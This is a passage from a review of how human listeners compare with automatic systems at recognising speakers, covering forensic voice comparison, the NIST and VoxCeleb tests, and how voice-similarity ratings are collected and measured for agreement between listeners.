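The automatic system turned each clip into an x-vector, a speaker embedding from a deep neural network. It then corrected for the difference in recording conditions, compared the two embeddings and converted the resulting score into an LR (calibration). The researchers fitted the calibration to other recordings with the same kinds of noise, leaving out the speakers in the pair under test.

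| Test | Judges | Pairs | System's Cllr | Best human Cllr | Humans who beat the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part I, casework audio | 169 individuals | 61 | 0.42 | 0.51 | None |
| Part I, with the system's LR on screen | 57 individuals | 61 | 0.42 | 0.43 | None |
| Part II, high-quality audio | 106 individuals | 58 | 0.10 | 0.23 | None |
| Part III, casework audio | 23 groups | 12 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 5 groups |

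The 169 listeners in Part I all had a university degree, since they were standing in for judges. Of the 53 Australians, 30 had a Cllr of 1 or more, as did 33 of the 61 North Americans and 41 of the 55 Spanish speakers. Every listener was also less accurate than the system, which was right on 87% of pairs. Most of the Australians had expected to do better than they did, and about half of them rated their own ability lower after the test than before it, though nobody had told them their results.

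The results of two listeners in Part I suggest that scores depended heavily on the numbers listeners chose, as well as on how well they heard. One always answered 2 to 1 and had a Cllr of 0.93, while another almost always answered 100 to 1 and had a Cllr of 2.29. These scores imply that both were right about 65% of the time.

One of the paper's reviewers made a similar objection and suggested calibrating the listeners' answers too. Basu and colleagues replied that nobody calibrates a judge. That seems a good reply for courtrooms, but a weaker one for a project that collects thousands of judgements as labels and could calibrate its listeners on pairs with known speakers. Calibration probably wouldn't close the gap between listeners and automatic systems, however. The paper describes a British experiment by Hughes and colleagues in which the best calibrated combination of many listeners' answers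 had a Cllr of 0.69, compared with 0.26 for an x-vector system.

There are other reasons for caution. Some online participants surely made less effort than a judge would, although that can hardly explain why the best of them did worse than the system. The system was also calibrated on recordings from the same conditions, while the listeners had no training. Morrison directs a company that sells forensic voice comparisons, and his laboratory developed the system. But the team has published the recordings, so anyone can repeat the test.

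### Showing listeners the system's answer

A judge would normally hear the recordings and the expert's conclusion together. To imitate this, the researchers gave 57 new North American listeners the system's LR for every pair, along with an explanation of LRs and the system's validation results. These listeners did much better than the North Americans who had only the recordings, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone, and the best results came from people whose answers stayed close to its LRs throughout. One participant was more accurate than the system, with 89% correct, and another matched its accuracy.

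Listening therefore mostly made the system's answer worse. The researchers conclude that judges should rely on a validated system and not supplement it by ear. Listeners who have already seen the system's score also can't check it independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

### The lean towards "different"

In Part I, 155 of the 169 listeners gave answers that favoured "different speakers" more than the system's did. The researchers suspected that this was because the same person would sound different in a noisy phone call and an echoing interview. In Part II, they warned 53 new North American listeners about this effect before the test. They also gave 51 other North Americans and 55 other Australians high-quality versions of the same speech.

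Neither change reduced the bias, and Basu and colleagues found that it was, if anything, stronger with the high-quality recordings. Clean audio reduced both kinds of error, but it reduced false alarms more than misses, so misses made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The researchers connect this to the voice-sorting experiments, which showed the same bias. The bias seems to come from how people listen to strangers rather than from the audio, so better recordings are unlikely to remove it from a set of labels.

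Part II also contains the study's best result by an untrained individual. With clean recordings, one Australian made 2 errors in 58 pairs (3.5%), while the best North American made 7 (12%) and the system made 1 (1.7%). Some people are evidently very good at this, but choosing the best of 55 listeners after the fact somewhat overstates that person's ability. Anyone recruiting such listeners would have to confirm their ability on new pairs.

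### Group consensus and averaged answers

Part III was about juries. The researchers wanted groups of 12 but had trouble getting people to turn up, and the 23 groups they analysed had 5 to 12 members. Each group met by video call and judged 6 same-speaker and 6 different-speaker pairs from Part I. For each pair, members first answered without conferring, then discussed it until they had an answer everyone would accept. The rules did not allow majority votes or averaging.

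The median group had a Cllr of 0.68, the best 0.38 and the worst 1.18. Five of the 23 groups beat the system's 0.60. The groups came closer to the system on simple error rates. If an answer of 1 counts as an error, 2 groups made fewer errors than the system, 8 made the same number and 13 made more. If answers of 1 are excluded, 8 groups did better than the system, 5 did equally well and 10 did worse.

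The selection of pairs put the system at a disadvantage. The researchers ranked the Part I pairs by the LRs the system had already given them and picked 12 at even intervals, which included more of its bad answers than a random choice would have. When they drew 6 pairs of each kind at random many times, the system's most common Cllr was 0.41. With only 12 pairs, one or two unlucky picks also greatly change any group's score.

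Groups did better when they discussed their answers than when their answers were averaged. Bali and colleagues compared each group's consensus with the geometric mean of the answers its members had given beforehand. If three people answer 10, 10 and 1/10, for example, the geometric mean is about 2.2. The averaged answers were better than those of typical individuals but had worse (higher) Cllr values than the consensus answers. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on estimation tasks had found that hearing other people's guesses makes a group less accurate. Averaging may have done worse partly because members who disagree produce an average close to 1, which improves Cllr only slightly even if it is on the correct side of 1. The groups were also small, and more independent listeners might have produced a better average.

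Neither method removed the bias towards "different". Every group's consensus and every set of averaged answers still leaned that way relative to the system. When answers of 1 are counted as errors, 20 of the 23 groups had a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate, and the other 3 had equal rates. This would be expected if pooling cancels only the errors that differ between people. The paper mentions a more dramatic example from Tangen and colleagues' work on fingerprints. Taking the most common verdict of three experts cut false alarms from 2.8% to zero, but doing the same with novices raised them from 60% to 71%.

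### The NIST tests

The idea that people are worse than machines at recognising speakers is older than x-vectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run regular evaluations of automatic speaker recognition since 1996, and in 2010 it added a test in which people could listen. *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition (HASR) in NIST SRE10* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2010) describes how the organisers made the test difficult. An automatic system picked out pairs of different speakers that it tended to confuse and same-speaker pairs that it scored low. The organisers then listened to these and kept the 9 different-speaker pairs that sounded most alike and the 6 same-speaker pairs that sounded least alike.

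Fifteen organisations submitted 20 sets of answers to those 15 pairs, some from listeners alone and some from listeners working with software. Each set contained between 2 and 11 errors, and in one set every answer was "same". Across all the sets, 46 of the 120 answers on same-speaker pairs were wrong (38%), as were 87 of the 180 on different-speaker pairs (48%). The leading automatic systems did better on these pairs and on a longer test of 150 pairs.

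The 2010 entrants erred more often towards "same", the opposite of the pattern in the courtroom study. This is probably because the NIST organisers had searched a large collection for different speakers who sounded alike, whereas the courtroom researchers paired different speakers at random. Disputes about synthetic voices are probably closer to the NIST test, because people bring them only when the voices already sound alike.

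Individual listeners varied widely in accuracy. In one experiment on the NIST pairs, which Basu and colleagues review in Part I, lay listeners' overall error rates ranged from 34% to 56%, their miss rates from 13% to 90% and their false alarm rates from 10% to 97%. In another, individual EERs ranged from 22% to 60%, and the whole panel's pooled and calibrated answers had a Cllr of 1.

NIST repeated the test in 2012 with 20 pairs. *BUT HASR'12 Experience* (Matějka, Glembek and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of ten people from a Czech speech technology group and its partners. None was a native speaker of English, and all could see the score from their own automatic system. They were right on 50% to 89% of the pairs they judged. The system was right on 70% or 75%, depending on whether someone had edited the recordings first. Only one person beat the 75%. He mostly listened for noise and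 differences between the microphones, rather than trying to decide who was speaking, and used these to work out when the system's score was likely to be misleading. He judged only 18 pairs, so he may have been lucky.

After the first test, Greenberg, Martin and Przybocki concluded in *Human Assisted Speaker Recognition* (2012) that the assumption of human superiority "needs to be qualified". NIST says the 2012 results confirmed that combining human expertise with automatic systems is a substantial challenge.

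### Human error rates on VoxCeleb

The human error rates that machine-learning papers quote come from VoxCeleb, a collection of clips from celebrity interviews on YouTube. For *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition* (2020), Huh, Heo and colleagues gave 2,000 pairs of clips to experienced workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The workers had up to 30 seconds per pair and answered on a five-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely the same". They judged 74% of pairs correctly, and their equal error rate (EER) was 26.5%.

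Four of the paper's authors, all speaker-recognition researchers, each judged 500 of the same pairs. Their overall EER was 15.8%, with individual EERs from 14.0% to 17.8%. They knew the collection well, including its statistics, which may have helped them. Their automatic system, trained without speaker labels, had an EER of 8.5% on the same pairs.

Automatic systems have since greatly widened their lead over human listeners. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) reports EERs of 0.58% and 0.47% for the winning systems of 2023, on a different set of VoxCeleb pairs. In *VoxSim*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues report an EER of 0.43% for a recent model and an average of 17.7% for the 12 people who rated pairs for their dataset.

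These figures come from conditions that suit the machines, because developers train them on thousands of speakers in the same sort of interview clip. The courtroom system, which uses similar technology, was wrong on 13% of pairs from the simulated phone calls and police interviews. That error rate is lower than any of the 169 listeners achieved, but far higher than 0.5%.

### Very short clips

Listeners have outperformed automatic systems, at least older ones, on very short recordings. Bali and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues with clean recordings of read sentences less than two seconds long. The researchers averaged the listeners' confidence scores for each pair and calibrated the result, which had a Cllr of 0.425, compared with 0.737 for an automatic system. The system used i-vectors, statistical speaker embeddings that came before x-vectors and need a fair amount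 of speech to work well. The 2020 comparison in which native listeners outperformed an automatic system also used read speech.

This exception is limited, because the winner was a calibrated average rather than any single listener, and x-vector systems work better on short clips than i-vector systems did. With slightly longer recordings, an i-vector system did better than pooled listeners in an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, which Basu and colleagues review. People listened for about 18 seconds on average, and their pooled answers had an EER of 27%. The system's EER was 23% with only 5 seconds of each recording and 7% with 20 seconds. A panel might still judge a two-second clip of clean speech better than a current system, but that would need to be tested.

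### How phoneticians compare voices

In the auditory-acoustic method, phoneticians play short stretches of speech many times and note how the speaker pronounces particular vowels and consonants, whether the voice is creaky or breathy, and the speaker's intonation and hesitations. They then measure the recording, typically its fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch, and its formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract that vary with the vowel and partly with the speaker's anatomy.

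Examiners can use listening and acoustic measurement to check each other. A telephone line removes the lowest frequencies and can shift the measured formants of some vowels, so a measured difference may come from the phone rather than the speaker. Careful listening can also mislead, for instance when two speakers of one dialect share a pronunciation that seems distinctive to an outsider. The examiner therefore also has to ask how common each shared feature is among comparable speakers, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

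Some examiners now also use an automatic system. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) describes the work of two of the three people who routinely did this kind of casework in the Czech Republic. For each recording, one of them wrote down an auditory impression, measured F0 and its variation where possible, and ran software that compares x-vectors and returns an LR. The examiner then noted anything odd at particular points in the recording and reached an overall conclusion.

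Limited evidence suggests that phoneticians outperform lay listeners. Basu and colleagues cite two results from the NIST tests, in which lay panels consistently did worse than automatic systems. In one, practitioners of the auditory-acoustic method had the same error rate as an automatic system, and in the other they had a lower equal error rate. Both comparisons used few examiners and few pairs, and the automatic systems of that time were weaker than today's. The VoxCeleb researchers also did far better than the crowdworkers, but they were engineers, not phoneticians. Matějka and colleagues suggested testing untrained listeners, system developers and phonetics students side by side, which would have been a better way to separate the effects of different kinds of training.

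Trained examiners may be most useful when they decline to answer. In the English case *R v Flynn*, phoneticians had said that the covert recordings were too poor to compare. The Court of Appeal ruled that police officers should not have testified to recognising the voices, partly because the recordings were poor, but it thought that a jury could make the comparison. An ordinary listening panel is in the same position as that jury, because its members are asked to give an answer for every pair of recordings.

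### Automatic scores and validation

One reason to keep a phonetician involved is that software will return a score for almost any two recordings, including ones unsuitable for comparison. Good average results can also hide poor results for some speakers. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) cites 2024 work on a forensic x-vector system that performed well overall but had much worse Cllr values for a minority of speakers. If the suspect is one of those speakers, the average overstates how reliable the system is in that case. Common embeddings also largely miss rhythm, so a phonetician may notice evidence that the software does not use.

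A score alone also gives a court no reasons to examine. Some researchers have tried to fix this with systems that calculate a separate LR for each of several describable attributes of a voice, then multiply the LRs. This assumes that the attributes are independent. If two of them are correlated, the product counts the same evidence twice and the final LR is too strong.

The people who made the system's answers worse in the courtroom study were untrained and had no measurements to work with, so the study doesn't settle whether a phonetician would improve on a system's output.

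The main reply to the phoneticians is that expertise cannot replace a measured error rate. Yang and colleagues say that examiners, whatever their method, should validate it under conditions close to those of the case, including the language, recording equipment, speaking style, and the length and quality of the recordings. They want validation to cover both discrimination (how well the method separates same-speaker from different-speaker pairs) and calibration (whether its LRs are as strong as they should be). The courtroom system's performance varied with recording conditions. Its Cllr was 0.21 on the full-length noisy recordings, about 0.4 when the researchers cut them to 15 seconds, and 0.10 on clean 15-second clips.

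Software can meet this standard much more easily than people can. Before the courtroom experiments, the researchers had run their system on 88,479 pairs. A pilot test with 122 pairs took too long and tired the human listeners, so the researchers halved it. A phonetician may need hours or days for one comparison, and could spend a career without judging enough pairs of known origin, in the right conditions, to establish an error rate as precisely. This practical difficulty isn't evidence that phoneticians are inaccurate, but it leaves a court knowing less about how accurate they are.

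The main guidance predates the current systems. *CoLMbo-SV* still cites the 2015 guidelines of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which cover the relevant population, mismatched recordings, calibration and reporting. Yang and colleagues draw on a 2021 consensus statement on validation, which recommends Cllr. Newer studies with practising examiners are very small. *Same Speaker, Not Human* compares the software's LRs against four genuine test recordings, which is enough to illustrate how examiners work but not to estimate how often they are wrong.

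A panel of listeners can meet the same requirement more easily than a phonetician can, because listeners are cheap to recruit and each needs to judge only some of the pairs. The organisers would have to include pairs that have the same kind of audio as the disputed pair and whose speakers they know from records, then publish the panel's misses and false alarms on those pairs.

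## Similarity ratings and agreement between listeners

Organisers can check a panel's identity judgements against pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, but they have no such check for perceived similarity. The best available test is whether listeners agree. If one listener's ratings predict another's, the ratings probably reflect something both of them hear.

Perceived similarity comes in degrees, whereas two recordings either come from the same speaker or don't. Two voices can sound vaguely alike, quite alike or almost indistinguishable. Researchers have to choose how listeners report this, and the choice affects the answers.

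### Ways of collecting similarity judgements

Speech synthesis researchers often measure voice similarity with a similarity mean opinion score (SMOS). Listeners hear a real recording of the target speaker and then a synthetic clip, and rate the resemblance from 1 to 5. The score is the average of their ratings. In *ParsVoice* (2025), which introduces a collection of Persian speech for training synthesis systems, 1 meant "Completely different, like another person", 3 meant "Moderate similarity" and 5 meant "Identical to the reference speaker". This scale mixes identity with similarity. A listener who is sure the clip is a different person with a very similar voice could reasonably answer 1 or 4. Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but listeners may not use the numbers that way.

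The Voice Conversion Challenge is a recurring contest between systems that make a recording of one person sound like another. Its organisers have asked listeners whether two recordings come from the same speaker, with four possible answers: same speaker, absolutely sure; same speaker, not sure; different speakers, not sure; and different speakers, absolutely sure. They can report the share of "same" answers, or use the degrees of certainty to calculate an equal error rate. The answers measure certainty about identity rather than similarity. A listener who hears an obvious difference but attributes it to a cold should still answer "same", and a listener can be absolutely sure that two voices belong to different people even though they sound quite alike.

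MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", is a test that the International Telecommunication Union standardised for judging audio quality. A listener compares several unlabelled clips with a labelled reference and scores each one from 0 to 100. Having all the clips on one screen makes small differences easier to hear. The unlabelled clips include a hidden copy of the reference and a deliberately bad version of it, called the anchor. Anyone who gives the hidden copy a low score probably wasn't listening carefully.

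Researchers have to adapt MUSHRA to measure voice similarity, for example by using another person's voice as the anchor. The hidden reference is harder to adapt. Listeners can easily spot an exact copy of the labelled recording. If researchers hide a different recording of the target speaker instead, a low score may be an honest answer, because recordings of one person can sound quite different.

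In a triplet test, listeners decide which of two voices sounds more like a third, without using a numerical scale. This removes differences in how people use numbers, but the number of possible questions grows quickly as voices are added. Twenty voices make 190 pairs but 3,420 triplet questions, because each voice can be the reference for any two of the others.

The result of a comparison also depends on which other voices listeners are offered. In *Just Because We Camp, Doesn't Mean We Should* (2024), a study of how speech synthesis treats gay speakers' voices, listeners heard a 30-second recording of a speaker, then chose the most similar voice from a synthetic clip of that speaker and clips of two other people. The measure of success was how often they chose the synthetic clip. A poor imitation can do well on this measure if the other two people sound nothing like the target.

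Best-worst choices get more out of each answer. In *An Evaluation Framework for Voice Reconstruction*, which tested 17 synthesis systems on speakers with speech disorders, listeners picked the clips that were most and least similar to a reference recording. With four clips on the screen, one such answer settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. The results come from a Plackett-Luce model, which gives each system *i* a positive "worth" *w*ᵢ such that:

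P(listener picks *i* as the most similar) = *w*ᵢ ÷ (sum of the worths of all the clips on offer)

These worths are only relative. They show which system listeners prefer, but even the best one may sound little like the target.

### What changes the scores

Small changes in wording can make the rating task easier or harder. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, asked people how *dissimilar* two voices were, because similarity was much harder to rate in a pilot. They then reversed the answers to get similarity scores. This assumes the two questions are exact opposites, which seems reasonable, but they did not test it.

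Instructions can also change which voice listeners choose. In the voice-reconstruction test, listeners were asked to choose the clip that could sound closest to the speaker before the speech impairment developed. A genuine recording of the speaker had a log worth of 0, and six of the 17 systems scored higher. The best scored 0.96, so the model predicts that listeners would pick its clip over the genuine recording about 2.6 times as often as the reverse (e^0.96 ≈ 2.6). The genuine recording would presumably have done much better if listeners had simply been asked about similarity.

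A system's score also depends on which other systems are in the test. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over most of the scale whatever they hear, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. The same clips might average 4 alongside poor imitations and 3 alongside excellent ones. SMOS values from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *ParsVoice* lists 4.03 for its own system, 3.98 for an earlier one and 4.86 for real speech, but warns that the raters and test conditions differed.

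The choice of raters can easily shift an average similarity rating by more than 0.05. The 11 men who rated the *ParsVoice* clips gave an average similarity of 4.30, while the 11 women gave 3.82. With groups this small, a few generous or strict raters could have caused the difference, so it is weak evidence about men and women in general.

Poor audio can hide a resemblance. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) used AI-generated music that was supposed to match reference clips, but one set of samples had audible artifacts. For those samples, participants choosing a match answered "neither" 52–64% of the time and agreed little more than they would have by chance. The Voice Conversion Challenge has asked listeners to ignore distortion and concentrate on the voice, but it's unclear how well people can do this.

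Ratings can also shift during a session. *A Collection of Pragmatic-Similarity Judgments over Spoken Dialog Utterances* (2024) measured how alike two utterances were in feeling, tone and intent, rather than in voice. All three groups of judges became slightly more generous as they went on, though the correlation between an item's position and its rating was at most 0.16. Some judges were much stricter than others, and some used a different range of the scale. Judges tended to give lower ratings to pairs of clips that differed more in length.

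Rules for excluding inattentive listeners can bias the results too. Jaggy and colleagues played two clips of the same man in three control trials, and excluded anyone who rated the dissimilarity above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, in more than one trial. This probably caught many inattentive people. But attentive listeners often hear one person as several, as the voice-sorting experiments showed, so a rule like this could also exclude people who honestly heard a difference and make the remaining listeners look more alike than people in general.

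Familiarity with the speaker also matters. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that people who don't know a speaker find it hard to judge habits such as rhythm and pronunciation. One short reference clip doesn't show which habits are typical of that person. People also seem to judge their own voice differently. In another of Jaggy and colleagues' experiments, participants rated how similar other voices were to their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings averaged about 0.1 lower than ratings of pairs of strangers.

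### Measuring agreement

An ordinary correlation can make listeners seem to agree more than they do. Suppose one listener rates four pairs of voices 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 because both put the pairs in the same order with the same spacing, but they never give the same pair the same rating.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the pairs:

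ICC = V(pairs) ÷ [V(pairs) + V(listeners) + V(rest)]

V stands for variance, the usual measure of how spread out numbers are. V(pairs) is large if some pairs consistently get higher ratings than others. V(listeners) is large if some listeners are stricter than others. V(rest) covers everything else, including personal opinions about particular pairs and inconsistency. This version measures absolute agreement, and the example above scores 0.77. A version that measures only consistency leaves out V(listeners) and gives the same two listeners a score of 1.

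Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that would occur if the ratings had nothing to do with the pairs:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The example scores 0.71 when disagreement is measured by squared differences. Alpha is useful for online tests because it still works when each listener rates only some of the clips. Studies with a few fixed categories often use Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance.

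All these coefficients depend on the recordings as well as the listeners. If every pair is about equally similar, V(pairs) is small, and the coefficient will be low even if the listeners are careful. Range also seemed to matter when people rated how old speakers sounded. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) found that listeners had less in common when the speakers were in their 20s to 40s than when they were in their 20s to 60s, and they think the narrower age range was the reason. A low coefficient may therefore mean that the voices were hard to rank, and a researcher can get a high one by including some pairs that are obviously alike and others that obviously aren't.

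### Reliability of an average

Averaging ratings across listeners makes them more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. The formula assumes that each rating is the sum of a value that all listeners share for that pair of voices and an error that is independent for each listener. If a single rating has total variance 1 and reliability *r*, the shared value has variance *r* and the error has variance 1 − *r*.

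Averaging *k* listeners leaves the shared value unchanged but divides the variance of the error by *k*. The reliability of the average, *R*, is the shared part of what remains:

*R* = *r* ÷ [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*] = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

This also limits how well a model can predict the average. The best possible model would predict the shared value perfectly but not the leftover error, so its correlation with the average would be √*R*, the noise ceiling. A model can score slightly higher on a small test, but only by luck.

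The table works this out for a single-rating reliability of 0.4.

| Listeners averaged | Reliability of the average (*R*) | Noise ceiling (√*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.8 ÷ 1.4 = 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 4 ÷ 4.6 = 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 12 ÷ 12.6 = 0.95 | 0.98 |

Averaging ratings over more listeners makes them more reliable, with most of the improvement coming from the first ten listeners. A correlation of 0.70 between a model and the average rating is therefore close to the maximum achievable with two listeners, but well below it with thirty.

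Real ratings can follow the formula closely. *Multidimensional Timbre Spaces of Cochlear Implant Vocoded and Non-vocoded Synthetic Female Singing Voices* had 29 people compare pairs of synthetic singing voices, some processed to imitate hearing through a cochlear implant. The ICC for a single listener was between 0.315 and 0.437, depending on the condition. From these values, the formula predicts 0.93 to 0.96 for the average of 29 listeners, and the paper reports 0.930 to 0.958. It warns against taking the higher figures as evidence that individual listeners agreed with each other. When a paper doesn't specify which kind of ICC it reports, the figure could be for a single listener or for the average.

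The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a bias that most listeners share, such as the accent bias described earlier, counts as part of the shared value. This isn't necessarily a problem for perceived similarity, since the voices may really sound more alike to those listeners.

Researchers can also use reliability to estimate how strong a correlation would be without the noise in people's ratings. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which is called correcting for attenuation. In Jaggy and colleagues' first experiment, the median correlation between one person's ratings and the similarity of the speaker embeddings was 0.37. The correction raised it to 0.48, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

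### Measured agreement on voice similarity

Jaggy and colleagues report some of the clearest figures for natural speech. In their second experiment, German listeners compared 50 pairs of male speakers in clips of up to five seconds, moving an unmarked slider between "little dissimilarity" and "great dissimilarity". Every listener rated all 50 pairs, then rated them all again. The researchers had used an automatic system to choose pairs ranging from very similar to very different, so a narrow range of voices is unlikely to explain any disagreement.

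The ICC across 44 listeners was 0.31 for a single rating. This implies a reliability of about 0.95 for the average of all 44 listeners, but only 0.69 for a panel of five. Individual listeners weren't very consistent either, with a median correlation of 0.57 between their first and second ratings. Ratings were most consistent for pairs that were very similar or very different.

Agreement was lower still for synthetic speech in *ParsVoice*. Native Persian speakers rated 90 clips, with a median of seven ratings per clip. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.146 for similarity, so listeners disagreed about 85% as much as they would have by chance. The estimated reliability of a seven-person average was 0.591, which puts the noise ceiling at about 0.77. All the clips came from one synthesis system, and they may not have differed much in how well they matched their targets.

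Careless listening can't fully explain the weaker agreement on similarity, because the same people agreed much better about how natural the clips sounded. Alpha for naturalness was 0.418, and the average of seven people's ratings had a reliability of 0.819. Perhaps people share a clearer idea of natural speech than of what makes two voices alike, or the clips varied more in naturalness.

Other studies report higher agreement. In *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (2024), similarity ratings of speakers with speech disorders had an inter-rater correlation of 0.61. *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation* reports an average correlation of 0.71 between 18 listeners who judged 166 pairs of sounds. However, these listeners judged imitation rather than how alike two speakers sounded. Each listener also rated every pair five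 times, and the researchers averaged those ratings before comparing listeners. Both figures are ordinary correlations, which ignore differences in how strictly listeners rate, so they tend to be higher than an ICC for absolute agreement.

Papers on speech synthesis rarely report how much their listeners agreed. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) make this point in *Attractive synthetic voices*, and criticise mean opinion scores for assuming that all listeners are alike. They also cite a 2023 review by Kirkland and colleagues, which found that papers often fail to describe the instructions, the steps on the rating scale or the listeners.

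A confidence interval on the average rating does not show whether listeners agreed with each other. *ParsVoice* reports an SMOS of 4.03 ± 0.08, and the interval is narrow because it combines about 600 ratings. Yet alpha shows that listeners barely agreed about which clips were the good imitations. This disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants to compare two systems, but it should matter to anyone who trains a model on the ratings of individual clips.

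### Music similarity and the ceiling on scores

*The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity* (Flexer and Grill, 2016) examines what happens when music systems come close to the limit set by human disagreement. It analyses the 2006 to 2014 results of a task in MIREX, an annual evaluation of music software. Programs searched thousands of songs for those most similar to a given song, and people then rated how similar the results sounded.

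In 2006, six programs each returned five songs for each of 60 queries, and three people graded how similar each song was to its query from 0 to 10. *On inter-rater agreement in audio music similarity* (Flexer, 2014) reports correlations between graders of 0.37 to 0.43, so one grader's scores explained only 14% to 18% of the variance in another's. Pairs that one grader scored at least 9 averaged 6.54 from the other two, and pairs that one grader scored below 1 averaged nearly 3 from the others.

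Flexer and Grill treat 6.54, or 65.4 on the 100-point scale of later years, as an upper bound on the average score that any program could get. The best program in 2006 averaged 43.0. In 2009, a program that compared timbre and rhythm averaged 64.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from the bound. It entered again every year until 2014 and performed about as well as the top programs each time, but no later winner averaged more than 58.6. In 2015, Flexer and Grill's team, which had been submitting this program, was the only one that wanted to enter, so the task did not take place.

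The evidence that programs had reached the upper bound is weaker than this history suggests. When Flexer and Grill combined the 2009 program's results from all its years, its average was about nine points below its peak and significantly below the bound. They accept that the songs or graders in 2009 may have favoured it by chance. The organisers also used only one grader per pair after 2006, so nobody can calculate separate bounds for those years.

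The bound is the average score that other people give to songs that one grader considers almost perfect matches. A program could in principle exceed it by finding songs that nearly everyone considers similar.

A contest can still rank programs when listeners disagree about individual pairs. From 2007, each program's average came from about 500 ratings with a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. If the ratings were independent, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so an improvement of five points should usually be detectable. However, Flexer and Grill cite work by Urbano and colleagues which found that some statistically significant differences between programs made no practical difference to users.

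Software can also exceed human agreement without being more accurate than people. In *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, four experts labelled the chords in 50 songs. Their labels matched 73% of the time on average with a simple major-minor vocabulary, and 54% with the most detailed one. Chord-recognition programs scored about 10 percent above the agreement between annotators, and the researchers suggest that the programs had learned the habits of particular annotators. This could also happen with a voice-similarity model if the same few listeners supplied both its training and test data.

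Flexer and Grill mainly recommend asking more specific questions, because "sounds similar" means different things to different people. The 2026 study of music matches similarly asked about separate attributes. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.60 for melody, lower for harmony and timbre, and between 0.32 and 0.47 for judgements of vocals. In MIREX 2006, it was 0.21 for overall similarity on a three-point scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different music and different answer options, but it suggests that specific questions help more with some attributes than with others.

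Choosing more similar listeners does not remove the disagreement. Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021), in *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation*, recruited people of similar age and musical background and had them repeat the test after two weeks. The listeners still agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with each other's. Agreement was lower when all the songs came from one genre, because listeners had been relying heavily on genre to judge similarity. In the same way, a voice test that includes men and women, or several accents, may show high agreement that disappears when all the speakers are women from one town.

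### Is disagreement noise or real difference?

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement between listeners as error. This is fair if the disagreement is random, but not if listeners consistently hear the voices differently.

There is good evidence that the ratings are noisy. Jaggy and colleagues' listeners often changed their own answers within a session, which is hard to explain by lasting differences in how people hear. Averaging can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in individual ratings. In the first experiment, one person's ratings correlated only moderately with the similarity of the embeddings. When the researchers sorted the pairs into ten levels of embedding similarity and averaged thousands of ratings, a simple curve explained 99.5% of the variance in the ten averages. But in the second experiment, which used far fewer pairs, a straight line explained only 41%.

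Two large panels would most likely give similar average ratings, so the average is a sensible measure for a synthesis company that wants to know which of two systems sounds more like the target speaker to most customers. Some listeners rate more strictly than others, but this matters little for the comparison as long as the same people rate both systems.

But people seem to listen for different things. In *Towards Precision Characterization of Communication Disorders using Models of Perceived Pragmatic Similarity* (2024), nine judges discussed why their ratings of the same pairs of clips differed. For some clips, some judges had focused on the feelings the speakers conveyed and others on the sound. The judges were rating feeling, tone and intent, but listeners who compare voices could also disagree about whether pitch or accent matters more.

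Suppose half of all listeners judge similarity mostly by pitch and the other half by accent, and that two speakers have the same pitch but different accents. In a panel of 30, fifteen people might rate the pair 5 and fifteen might rate it 1. The mean is 3, although nobody thinks the voices are moderately similar. A second large panel would also average about 3, so the result would look reliable.

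Listeners may disagree more about voices that differ in many ways. *Individual Differences in Voice Quality Perception* found that listeners differed more in judging pathological voices, which varied widely, than in judging normal voices, which were acoustically much more alike. This is contrary to the usual rule that a wider range of material raises agreement, and the paper suggests that traditional ways of assessing listeners' reliability may be unsuitable for voices. The rating scale may also contribute to the disagreement, since *Sources of listener disagreement in voice quality assessment* concludes that traditional scales seem poorly suited to measuring vocal quality.

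Repeated ratings can separate noise from lasting differences between listeners. An unusual rating given once could be a slip, but if the listener gives it again, it more likely reflects how they hear the voice. Lavan and Sutherland used this method to study first impressions. About 30 people rated each characteristic, and every listener rated every voice twice. For traits such as trustworthiness and friendliness, personal differences explained at least as much of the variation as shared impressions did. For how masculine or feminine a voice sounded, shared impressions clearly explained more. A good deal of inconsistency also remained, generally more than in ratings of faces.

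Similarity ratings may not divide up in the same way as ratings of trustworthiness. Jaggy and colleagues' results suggest some lasting differences between listeners, because listeners agreed with themselves (0.57) more than with each other (0.31). But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is an absolute-agreement ICC, which also falls when people use different parts of the slider. Listeners also gave both sets of answers in the same session, so they may have remembered some of their first answers.

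If the differences between listeners are real, even a model that predicts the average listener perfectly will do badly for many individuals. A model that learned how each person listens could do better, and its accuracy would be limited by that person's consistency rather than by agreement between listeners.

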